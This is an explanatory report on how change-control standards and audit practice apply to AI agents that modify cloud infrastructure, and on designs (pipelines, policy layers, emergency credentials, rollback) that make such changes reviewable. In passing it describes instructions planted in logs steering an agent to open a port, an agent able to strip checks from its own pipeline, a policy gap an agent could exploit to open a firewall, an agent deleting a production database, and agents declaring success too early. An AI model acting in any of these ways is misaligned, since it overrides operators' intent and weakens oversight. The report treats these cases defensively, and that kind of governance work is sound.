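Auditors rarely have time to examine every change, so they take a sample. For each sampled change, they look for evidence that somebody requested, tested and approved it, and that only permitted people or systems carried it out. Stanford University IT's *Change control policy*, which covers the university's card payments, requires documentation of impact and approval for each sampled change.

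If the auditor picks the sample from a list of pull requests, it can't include the 3 a.m. rule, which never had a pull request. The payment-card standard avoids this problem. According to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, an unofficial copy of the text, the assessor starts from recent changes to the system and traces them back to their documents. For the payments firewall, the auditor could draw the sample from CloudTrail.

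| Evidence | Direct command | Pull request and pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The engineer's message to the agent, if the company kept it | The pull request's description or a linked ticket |
| Test | Often none beforehand. The agent may have tested the connection afterwards. | The plan and the results of automated checks |
| Approval | None, unless somebody confirmed the command | The second engineer's recorded approval |
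| Permitted implementer | The role in CloudTrail, plus proof that the agent was allowed to use it | The pipeline's role, plus proof that other roles can't change the firewall |
| Way to reverse it | A written procedure for removing the rule, if one exists | A procedure for reverting the commit and applying the code again |

The code change could still fail the card standard's testing requirement. The standard requires a test that the change doesn't harm security, but a Terraform plan only lists what will change. A rule that rejects wide address ranges would be better evidence, as would a test showing that an address outside the partner's network still can't connect.

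A small sample can easily miss rare violations. If a share d of all changes lacks approval and the auditor examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

```
1 - (1 - d)^n
```

If 2% of changes are unapproved, a sample of 25 has only about a 40% chance of including one. The auditor would need a sample of about 150 to raise that chance to 95%. If the company normally uses a pipeline, the auditor can filter CloudTrail for firewall changes that the pipeline's role didn't make and examine all of those. The auditor can also check the setting that stops unapproved code from merging. Provided nobody could turn it off, that setting is evidence about every change in the pipeline, not just the sampled ones.

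### What the main standards require

The standards differ in how much of the procedure they fix.

| Standard or law | Who follows it | How much of the procedure it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Service companies whose customers want an independent report on their controls | Little. The company designs its own controls. |
| ISO 27001, control 8.32 | Organizations that want a security certificate | Little. Procedures must exist, and a companion standard suggests their content. |
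| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), requirement 6.5.1 | Companies that handle payment card data | A list of required elements, or another method that achieves a stated objective |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies and others that adopt it | A series of steps with blanks for the organization to fill in |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies | A list of required elements, including independent approval |

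SOC 2 comes closest to requiring only an outcome. Its criterion for changes, quoted in *SOC 2 Academy* (Kirkpatrick, 2019), requires a company to authorize, document, test, approve and implement changes "to meet its objectives". A supporting point, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, describes a process for approving changes before implementation. Such points guide the auditor and aren't separate requirements, so a company can try to show that a different control works equally well.

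On changes to information systems, ISO 27001 requires only that they "shall be subject to change management procedures", as quoted in Cloudaware's *8.32 Change management*. The details are in ISO 27002, which the Bureau of Indian Standards also publishes as a national standard, *IS/ISO/IEC 27002* (2022). It recommends that companies assess a change's impact on everything that depends on it, authorize and test the change, plan how to reverse it, keep records of all this, and update their operating documentation. If a company treats its Terraform files as that documentation, a direct change that nobody adds to the code doesn't follow this advice, even if somebody approved it.

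The payment card standard, PCI DSS, requires a reason for and a description of each production change, its security impact, documented approval by authorized parties, a security test, and a procedure for returning to a secure state. According to WithPCI's summary of a related requirement, all changes to firewalls and similar controls must go through this process. A company can instead take the "customized approach" and meet the objective its own way, but it must still track and authorize every change and evaluate its impact. An agent limited to a few narrow tools might well qualify under this approach.

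NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires organizations to review proposed changes, approve or reject them, and document the decisions. It leaves some details open, such as how long to keep the records. CSF Tools' *CM-3* shows that changes to moderate- and high-impact systems must be tested before they are final, and that only high-impact systems must also block changes automatically until someone approves them.

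NIST's catalogue requires audit records to show the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved. The CloudTrail entry for the partner's rule contains all of these, but the catalogue also requires the company to record its decision to approve the change.

The catalogue also comes closest to requiring infrastructure code. It requires a baseline configuration, a documented and formally reviewed description of the system. Keeping earlier versions for rollback is optional. Terraform files in Git work well for both, but NIST doesn't specify a format.

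The EU's detailed rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act cover all changes to systems and security parameters, which would include a change to a firewall rule. The text on EUR-Lex requires a financial company to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them, and to document each change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome. A shorter article for firms under a simplified framework, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, still requires them to record all changes to their systems.

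The same EU rules make it risky to let an agent use an engineer's account. Companies must uniquely identify the people and systems that access their information, limit shared accounts as far as possible, and be able to identify users "for the actions performed in the ICT systems at all times". If the log shows only the engineer's session, the company has not identified the agent that acted.

### Is a prompt an approval?

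Dortort, who argues that agents should only propose changes, asks whether a human prompt counts as approval. A prompt is usually better evidence of a request than of approval. When the engineer asks the agent to let the partner's server through, the rule doesn't exist yet, so nobody can have assessed its effects. If the agent then admits 256 addresses, the prompt doesn't show that anyone approved the other 255.

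If an engineer with the authority to approve firewall changes types the exact address and port into the prompt, that could satisfy the card standard's wording on documented approval, as long as the company also recorded the security impact and the test. It wouldn't satisfy the EU rules, because the same person requested and approved the change. If the agent displayed its command and that engineer clicked "yes", the engineer would have approved a specific change but would still be approving their own request, which the EU rules don't allow.

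Dortort also asks who authorized a change if an attacker planted instructions in a log that the agent read. Under these standards, the simplest answer is that nobody did. The attacker isn't an authorized party, and an engineer who asks an agent to investigate an error hasn't asked it to open a port. The company has an unauthorized change and a security incident, even though the agent's credentials were valid.

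An agent that starts work from an automatic alert is a harder case because no person prompts it. The only possible approval is what the company gave in advance when it decided what the agent could do.

### Who is the author, and who may review?

Suppose Maria asks an agent to write the Terraform block. The agent opens a pull request from its own account, and Maria approves it. The code platform records two identities, but Maria controlled the change from beginning to end.

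Separation of duties should prevent one person from prompting an agent to make a change and then approving it. ISO 27002 describes the purpose of this control as stopping one individual from carrying out conflicting duties alone, and its first example is "initiating, approving and executing a change". The person who prompted the agent should therefore count as the author, and someone else should approve the change. Giving the agent its own account improves the audit trail but can make a missing second reviewer harder to notice. An auditor should find out who prompted the agent as well as which account opened the pull request.

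Maria also remains responsible for the result. Under ISO 27002, people who delegate security tasks stay accountable and should check that the work was correct. This principle applies equally to an agent, although the standard was presumably written with human colleagues in mind.

Whether a second agent can approve the first one's work depends on each rule's wording. NIST's optional rule on dual authorization clearly means people, because it requires two qualified individuals who are accountable for the change. Its general control on separation of duties is looser, and STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* quotes it as dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". The EU rules refer to independent functions. The card standard refers to authorized parties, but its good-practice advice is that individuals with suitable authority and knowledge should approve changes.

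A company could argue that a reviewing agent run by its security team is a separate role or function. That argument fails if Maria can edit both agents' instructions, because she alone would again control the whole change. Both agents might also read the same planted text and make the same mistake. ISO 27002 advises companies to consider collusion when they separate duties, and two agents misled this way could defeat the control without intending to collude. It is safer to count the agent's review as a test and have a person approve the change.

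Small companies may not have a second engineer available. ISO 27002 acknowledges that they can find it difficult to separate duties and suggests other controls, such as monitoring, audit trails and supervision by managers. It still recommends that no single person be able to change both development and production systems without prior review. The PocketOS agent had that ability, and it deleted the production database while working in a test environment.

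### Pre-approved and emergency changes

Many companies let routine changes skip individual review. A policy template from WithPCI defines a standard change as low-risk, routine and pre-approved, with an established procedure. Changes that are neither routine nor urgent go through a full assessment and an advisory board.

A prepared workflow fits the standard category well because people have already approved its steps. An agent with a shell fits badly because the company can't approve a procedure the agent will invent later. The company could instead approve limits on what the agent does. For example, it might allow the agent to add one address at a time, only from the list of partner servers, only on port 443 and only for seven days.

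None of the five standards clearly rules this out. The auditor would need evidence that software enforced the limits and a record of every change made under them. The company should also renew the approval when the vendor changes the model.

The 3 a.m. rule could instead be an emergency change. The EU rules require procedures to document, reassess and approve emergency changes, including workarounds, after they are made. The agent could add the partner's rule at 3 a.m., and a colleague could review it at 9 a.m. and have it removed if it was wrong. Hicomply (2023), which sells compliance software, also lists an emergency process as part of SOC 2's change criterion.

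The card standard is less clear. Requirement 6.5.1 has no exception for emergencies, but it doesn't specify when approval must happen. A neighbouring requirement, listed by Cloudaware, separates roles so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed", which suggests approval should come first. A payments company would be wise to have an approver on call.

Letting an agent make emergency changes before they are approved makes more sense when someone can reverse them, because approval the next morning can't restore a deleted database. The emergency process is also meant to be used rarely. If an agent responds to 30 alerts a night and treats each one as an emergency, a colleague has 30 changes to approve every morning, and most changes are no longer reviewed in advance. An auditor can detect this by comparing the number of emergency changes with the number of real incidents.

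The agent also shouldn't hold the `OnCallAdmin` role permanently just to be ready if something breaks. The EU rules require companies to grant privileged, emergency and administrator access only when someone needs to use it or for a particular occasion.

### When the EU AI Act's logging duties apply

The EU AI Act has separate logging duties for high-risk AI systems, which will seldom include an agent that manages firewalls. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The companies that provide and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

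One high-risk category in the EU AI Act covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services, data centres and internet exchange points. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, describe these components as directly protecting physical infrastructure or people's health, safety and property. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity.

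An agent that controls a data centre's fire alarms could therefore be high-risk, while one that restarts web servers or opens a port for a partner normally wouldn't be, even in the same building. A company that puts a general operations agent in charge of the alarms may change the system's intended purpose, and could then take on the provider's duties as well as the user's.

These duties haven't started yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

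Meeting these duties wouldn't be enough to pass a change audit. Article 12 is about detecting risks and monitoring how the system works, and doesn't require a record of who approved a firewall rule. But keeping logs for at least six months would help an auditor who finds a January change in June, after CloudTrail's default history has expired.

### Guidance written for agents

Standards bodies and regulators have begun to address agents directly, but little of their guidance is binding. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its SP 800-53 controls to AI, with separate guidance for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) places the volume on agents last in the planned series, which NIST expects to finish in 2027. In October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), listed no draft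 for agents. (The new title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) Until the volume on agents appears, US agencies have to interpret phrases such as "two qualified individuals" themselves.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a national framework for AI agents. According to Chambers and Partners' *Fintech 2026* (2026), its main elements include limiting an agent's access to tools and data, and defining significant checkpoints that require human approval. This leaves room for agents to take minor actions without asking.

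In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime with financial and technology companies. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the framework puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution to verify and record the action.

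This would allow direct operation in principle, because the check applies to the proposed action and doesn't require a code file. But the framework is about agents that carry out financial tasks, so applying it to servers and firewalls is an extension. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) also notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so a bank's auditor can't treat a missing checkpoint as a breach.

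The guidelines that MAS issued on October 7, 2026 carry more weight. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they set out what supervisors expect of all financial institutions using any kind of AI, and that these expectations are proportionate to the risk. Institutions are also accountable for AI from outside suppliers, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank would therefore be accountable if an agent it bought opened the bank's firewall to the wrong addresses.

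The expectations on oversight apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

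## How can direct agent operations be made reviewable?

A company has several options between giving an agent a shell and making every change wait for a pull request. The agent can write code for a pipeline to apply, send its requests through software that checks them, or build a workflow that later runs without it. In an emergency, it can act directly with a credential that expires within minutes. Each design lets people make or check some decisions before the change. There is little evidence that these designs work, because most descriptions come from the companies that sell the tools.

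### The agent writes code and a pipeline applies it

In this design, the agent opens a pull request, and only the pipeline can change AWS. Many teams already work this way. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure code on GitHub. The number with traces of an AI agent rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total.

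Agents' pull requests take longer to review. Their median size was 302 lines when a developer submitted the agent's work and 247 when the agent was openly the author, compared with 71 for people's pull requests. Within the same repository, maintainers merged the developer-submitted ones 4.0 percentage points less often than people's pull requests, and the agent-authored ones 10.4 points less often. The lower merge rates are weak evidence of worse code, since most of the refused agent pull requests had no stated reason.

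Barrak and colleagues also used language models to label what each change did, and checked samples of the labels by hand. Of the pull requests in which agents added resources to existing code, as they would for the partner's rule, 24.1% broadened someone's access. About a quarter of agents' migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data, although the researchers call this label tentative. They suggest letting agents handle changes to existing settings and giving additions, migrations and removals a targeted review. They chose their thresholds after seeing the results, so a company should treat these suggestions as a starting point.

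Software can do part of the review. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* lists four conditions for correct Terraform code: valid syntax, settings that match the current provider version, consistent dependencies, and compliance with the organization's policies. A firewall rule that allows traffic from the wrong address could meet all four, so a person still has to check the code.

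Of the four designs, this one leaves the best audit trail, and anyone can apply the reviewed file again. It doesn't necessarily limit the blast radius, because one pipeline role may be able to change every system the company owns. The payments firewall should have its own role and state file. If the agent can also edit the pipeline's configuration, it can remove the checks on its own work, so changes to that configuration need a separate approver.

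The main drawback is delay. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports integration delays of roughly 16 to 50 hours for agent pull requests that modified the pipeline. A one-rule firewall change should go through much faster, but it still has to wait for a second engineer, even at 3 a.m.

### A layer that keeps state and checks policy

Spacelift Intent lets an agent change infrastructure without writing Terraform code, but it keeps several parts of Terraform. It launched in October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and became generally available in March 2026 (IT Brief New Zealand, *Spacelift unveils AI layer to speed cloud infrastructure*, 2026).

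When an engineer asks for a change, Intent finds the right provider plugin in the public registry of OpenTofu, an open-source version of Terraform, and reads which settings the plugin accepts. The language model chooses the settings, and Intent checks the proposed operation against the company's policies. If the operation passes, the plugin, which is ordinary software, makes the API calls. Intent then saves the resource's new state and adds the operation to a history.

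Spacelift's *Intent policy* explains that a policy receives the resource's current and proposed settings and can allow or deny the operation. If no rule matches, the operation waits for a person. The payments company could use a policy like this one, in a language called Rego:

```
package spacelift

allow contains message if {
  rule := input.resource.proposed_state
  input.resource.resource_type == "aws_security_group_rule"
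  input.resource.operation == "create"
  rule.type == "ingress"
  rule.security_group_id == "sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890"
  rule.protocol == "tcp"
  rule.from_port == 443
  rule.to_port == 443
  rule.cidr_blocks == ["203.0.113.25/32"]
  message := "Partner server on port 443"
}
```

The agent could add the partner's rule at once, but a rule for `203.0.113.0/24` would wait for approval. However, the policy doesn't check the separate field for IPv6 addresses in Terraform's firewall rule resource. If the agent put the partner's address in the IPv4 field and every IPv6 address in the IPv6 field, Intent would allow the request automatically. If a company forgets to attach any policy, Intent allows every operation.

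Spacelift's pages are inconsistent about whether Intent shows a plan. Its announcement says that users keep "plan/apply", while *Infrastructure at the speed of thought* says there are "no plan-apply cycles". Intent evaluates its policies for each resource operation, so an engineer approving a request for five resources may well see five separate decisions instead of one list.

Intent's saved state records what exists, but giving the agent the same request again may produce different settings. To get a repeatable description, the company can export the project as code. Spacelift's *Intent to IaC* recommends running the new code once and confirming that it proposes no changes.

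The hosted version's history records when each operation happened, its details, and who or what triggered it. An auditor would still need the engineer's conversation with the agent to learn why the operation was performed. The free version keeps its history and state in a local database file. Spacelift warns that anyone who deletes this file loses track of the resources, which keep running in the cloud.

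To limit damage, Intent blocks the deletion of a resource while another one depends on it, and it allows only one session at a time to work on a project. According to Spacelift's *Working with projects*, Intent records a dependency when one resource's settings use a value from another. It therefore wouldn't record a dependency between a firewall rule and a monthly accounting job that needs the rule but doesn't refer to it.

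Spacelift recommends Intent for prototypes and tests, and Terraform for production. Spacelift (2026) repeated in March that code is still the right foundation. But the announcement also suggests using Intent for incident response, and its example, an urgent copy of a database, sounds like a production change. Besides paying for the subscription, teams have to write good policies and move anything that becomes permanent into code.

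### Does a narrower interface help?

No independent test of Intent seems to be public. The closest evidence is a small experiment in *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026), in which the same model managed an emulated network through different interfaces. One interface gave the agent a raw shell. Another accepted only a structured request describing the desired service, and software then made the changes, checked them and reversed them if they failed.

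The agent had to add two sites to a customer's 25-site network, move two and remove one. Using the shell, it failed all six attempts, setting up about 85% of the connections each time before reaching its 40-step limit. Using structured requests, it succeeded in all six attempts, taking three steps and processing about a ninth as much text.

The agent did not damage another customer's service through either interface. The researchers attribute this to the network, which kept customers' traffic separate whatever the agent did. They also tested a list of forbidden destructive commands, which made no detectable difference. This suggests that a company should use structured requests to help agents finish their work, and rely on permissions and separation between systems to contain mistakes.

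Six attempts are very few, and the researchers had built the structured interface themselves in earlier work. They acknowledge that the test can't separate the effect of structured requests from the effect of the engineering behind them. They also warn that an agent can't use such an interface for a change its designers didn't anticipate.

### Workflows that run without the agent

Swamp, the tool Kief Morris used for a personal project, has the agent work out a task once and save it as a program. Swamp comes from System Initiative, whose chief executive, Adam Jacob, was previously chief technology officer at Chef.

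In Swamp, a model is a description of one operation, with its permitted inputs and the form of its results. The agent writes these models, connects the operations into a workflow and saves the files in a Git repository. Anyone can then run the workflow without a language model.

The independent *Swamp tutorial* builds a workflow that checks two websites. One step records each site's status and response time, and a later step fails the workflow if either site is unhealthy. In a test with one deliberately broken address, Swamp saved the failed result before failing the workflow. Because recording and checking are separate steps, an auditor has a record of what happened whether or not the run passed.

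A workflow for the payments firewall would have to check the partner's address before adding the rule. If the address was wrong and the workflow checked it only afterwards, the wrong server would already have access.

Like a saved script, Swamp repeats the same steps each time, even if they rely on an outdated assumption. The workflow's author also decides how much run history to keep. The workflow in the tutorial keeps the latest 100 results, so a check that ran every five minutes would start overwriting its oldest results after a little more than eight hours. By default, Swamp stores this history on the machine where it runs, though a team can move it to shared cloud storage.

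Swamp by itself does little to limit how much damage a workflow can do. It uses whatever credentials it finds in the engineer's shell, so a workflow that Maria starts has Maria's permissions. Its documentation says people can review workflows before they touch production, but also describes agents that create workflows and run them immediately. A company therefore has to enforce review itself. The tutorial recommends human approval before any destructive step.

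In RedMonk's *"Absolute AI Maximalist" Adam Jacob on Building Software That Builds Software*, Jacob says that nobody has ever read Swamp's 150,000 lines of code. His team relies on a large set of acceptance tests that the agents writing the code can't change. A company that wants to use Swamp's history as audit evidence should first compare some of that history with CloudTrail, although the lack of human review doesn't show that Swamp is unreliable.

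Building and testing a workflow is worth the effort only if somebody runs it repeatedly. The tutorial calls Swamp overkill for a one-line scheduled job. Neither the tutorial nor Morris measured how much more reliable the saved workflows were.

### Emergency access

If a change is urgent and no workflow covers it, the company can let the agent act directly under temporary restrictions. Engineers often call this break-glass access. For the partner's server, it could work like this:

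1. Maria describes the problem, and the agent proposes an exact command.
2. A small program saves a record of the request and the proposed change.
3. Maria confirms the command, and the program issues a credential that works only on the payments firewall.
4. The program saves the firewall's current rules.
5. The agent adds the rule and tests the connection.
6. The credential expires.
7. In the morning, a colleague reviews the change, and the agent proposes the missing Terraform code.

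On AWS, a temporary credential can last as little as 15 minutes. The program could request one like this:

```
aws sts assume-role \
    --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/PaymentsFirewallEmergency \
    --role-session-name incident-4412-agent \
    --source-identity maria \
    --duration-seconds 900
```

CloudTrail would then show both Maria's name and a session that clearly belongs to the agent. The role limits which firewall the agent can change, but the agent could still use this credential to open that firewall to every address. To prevent this, the program can hold the credential instead of giving it to the agent, and run only the command Maria confirmed.

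The program should refuse to issue a credential until it has saved the record. That way the agent can't make a change first and explain it later. The record might look like this:

```
{
  "incident": "incident-4412",
  "requested_by": "maria",
  "reason": "Partner moved to a new server",
  "target": "sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890",
  "change": "allow tcp 443 from 203.0.113.25/32",
  "state_before": "incident-4412/rules-before.json",
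  "undo": "revoke tcp 443 from 203.0.113.25/32",
  "independent_approval": "pending",
  "review_due": "2026-01-14T09:00:00Z",
  "code_pull_request": "pending"
}
```

The record marks unfinished work as "pending" instead of leaving the field blank. The team shouldn't close the incident until both pending fields have an answer. An agent or a tool such as NSync can draft the missing code for an engineer to check.

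Unlike the credential, the firewall rule doesn't expire by itself. The company could have a scheduled job remove the rule after seven days unless someone has merged the code. This would prevent forgotten rules from accumulating, but it would also cut the partner off if the engineers just forgot to merge. A warning two days before the removal would help prevent that.

Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, recommends introducing such access in stages. At first, a person approves or declines each exact proposal while the team measures how well approvals, changes and rollbacks work. The team then automates responses only for types of incident that have been handled well, and keeps reviewing samples. A fixed workflow, rather than the agent, should control the pause for approval and the record. This is vendor advice without supporting measurements, but it is consistent with the finding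 that agents often declare success too early.

Emergency access is the fastest of the four designs and the least reproducible, at least until someone updates the infrastructure code to match the changes. Staff have to prepare the roles and test the program during working hours, then review each use the next morning.

### When two agents change the same machine

Two agents responding to the same outage may undo each other's work even if both have narrow, approved credentials. CloudWeaver, a coordination layer that Li and colleagues described in July 2026, intercepts agents' requests before they reach the cloud provider.

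In one example, agent A's task is to delete a virtual machine permanently, while agent B's is to replace it. A may keep retrying until it destroys the replacement. If A instead deletes the machine first, B detects that it is missing and builds a new one. The outcome depends on timing, and neither agent can learn about the other from the provider's error message.

CloudWeaver keeps one shared map of the company's cloud resources and their dependencies. Each agent session gets a view of only the part of the map relevant to it. When an agent sends a request, CloudWeaver checks it against that session's view, for example to confirm that the machine exists and that the session may change it. After the provider responds, CloudWeaver updates the view of every affected session so that agents don't act on outdated information.

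It then uses locks to prevent incompatible operations from running at the same time. To create a machine, a session takes an exclusive lock on the new machine and its network card. It also takes a weaker lock, called an intention lock, on the region, network and subnet that contain them. Two sessions can hold intention locks on the same subnet, so both can create machines there at once. To delete the subnet, a session needs an exclusive lock on it and must wait for the others to finish.

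Locks on individual resources can't prevent agents from jointly exceeding a limit. If a subnet has five free addresses and two sessions each need three, both could check, find enough space and start work. CloudWeaver reserves capacity before it sends a request to the provider:

```
in use + reserved + requested  ≤  limit
```

The first session reserves three addresses, which leaves two, so CloudWeaver holds back or rejects the second request. It tells the blocked agent which resource or limit caused the conflict and what the other session is trying to do. In the virtual machine example, this information would let agent A or B stop and ask instead of retrying. A person or a company policy still has to determine whether the machine should exist.

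In the six-operation Azure test by Li and colleagues, two operations conflicted because they tried to add a subnet to the same network at the same time. CloudWeaver ran those two one after the other and let independent work continue in parallel.

This shows that it can handle one real conflict without slowing everything down. The test didn't include the delete-and-replace example or measure how agents respond to conflict reports. The researchers also proved mathematically that the protocol can't deadlock, so sessions can't wait for each other forever. The proof doesn't show that CloudWeaver's rules match what Azure, AWS or Google does.

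CloudWeaver could work beneath any of the four designs, but only for requests that pass through it. An engineer who bypasses it by using the web console could still delete a machine that an agent is updating. CloudWeaver isn't meant to check whether a change is wise. If no other session were using the firewall, it could allow a rule that opened the payments port to the whole internet.

### What undo can and can't restore

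An agent's operator can reverse a change by restoring a saved copy of the earlier state or by running a command with the opposite effect. For firewall rules, the opposite command is usually safer. If the program saved the rules at 3:05, before the agent added its own, and a colleague added a rule for another partner at 3:10, restoring the saved copy would remove both new rules. Revoking only the agent's rule would leave the colleague's in place.

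A longer repair needs a list of commands that undo each step, normally run in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system that divides a repair into small groups of actions. It saves the state before each group and keeps a list of what it has done. If the production system gets worse, a separate undo agent works back through the list. *POLAR* objects that people can audit such a rollback only after it has run. A company can reduce this problem by requiring the agent to write the undo command beside each proposed command. A reviewer can then see in advance which steps cannot be undone.

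Even a listed undo command may fail, for example because the provider rejects it or the agent's credential has expired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one proposed rollback system works only if the opposite actions exist and succeed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rewinding an agent's conversation by removing messages doesn't undo file changes or requests sent to other systems.

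Deleted data can be restored only if a copy exists, and restoring that copy can erase newer data. If the payments service handles 200 payments a minute and the agent restores a snapshot from 20 minutes earlier, the database loses its record of 4,000 payments. The customers have still paid, so the service might charge some of them again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback. Software can reduce this risk by keeping a separate log of payments and other external actions, and checking it before repeating any of them.

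Nobody can reliably recall a message after it leaves the company, so the agent can hold outgoing messages in an outbox until the whole change has passed its checks. In the partner's case, an email saying access is ready would wait until the connection test succeeded. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that holding external actions for validation this way reduced irreversible mistakes.

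If the agent prints a secret such as a database password in its transcript, deleting the line doesn't stop anyone who has already copied the password from using it. The company has to issue a new password, disable the old one, and check whether anyone misused it in the meantime.

Few agent systems can undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing effects outside the agent was rarer still. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving enough state to reverse every destructive action within the company's own systems, and requiring a person's approval before any action that would have irreversible effects on outside systems.

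### Matching the design to the operation

The best design depends mainly on whether somebody can reverse the change, how urgent it is, and how often it will recur.

| Kind of operation | Example | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Listing the firewall's rules | Direct commands with a read-only credential | The agent needs many queries to diagnose a fault, and they normally leave nothing to undo. |
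| Reversible and temporary | Creating a test server for an afternoon | A layer with state and policy checks | The saved state shows what to delete later, and nobody has to maintain code. |
| Reversible and lasting | Adding a partner during working hours | Code and a pipeline | There is time for a review, and the company will need the rule if it rebuilds the firewall. |
| Reversible and urgent | Adding a partner at 3 a.m. | Emergency access | A colleague can remove a wrong rule in the morning, and waiting costs the partner business. |
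| Irreversible | Deleting an old database | Code and a pipeline, with a person approving the final plan | A later review can't bring back the data. |
| Recurring | Replacing a password every month | A saved workflow | People can test the steps once, and the agent doesn't have to decide them again. |

Some operations belong in two rows. A monthly deletion of old backups is recurring and irreversible, so it should be a saved workflow that pauses for approval. Shutting down a server before an intruder copies its data is irreversible and urgent. The company should wake someone to make that decision, even if it lets the agent prepare the command.

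Operations in the read-only row need a credential that can't write, because a command that sounds harmless may not be. The Prisma comparison command emptied a production database. The credential also shouldn't be able to read passwords or customer records unless the diagnosis requires them, since reading a secret is enough to expose it.

Companies can make some operations safer by changing how an agent's tools are set up. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that the share of an agent's actions that can be reversed depends on this setup, and that a company can work out that share before the task begins. For example, Railway delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours.
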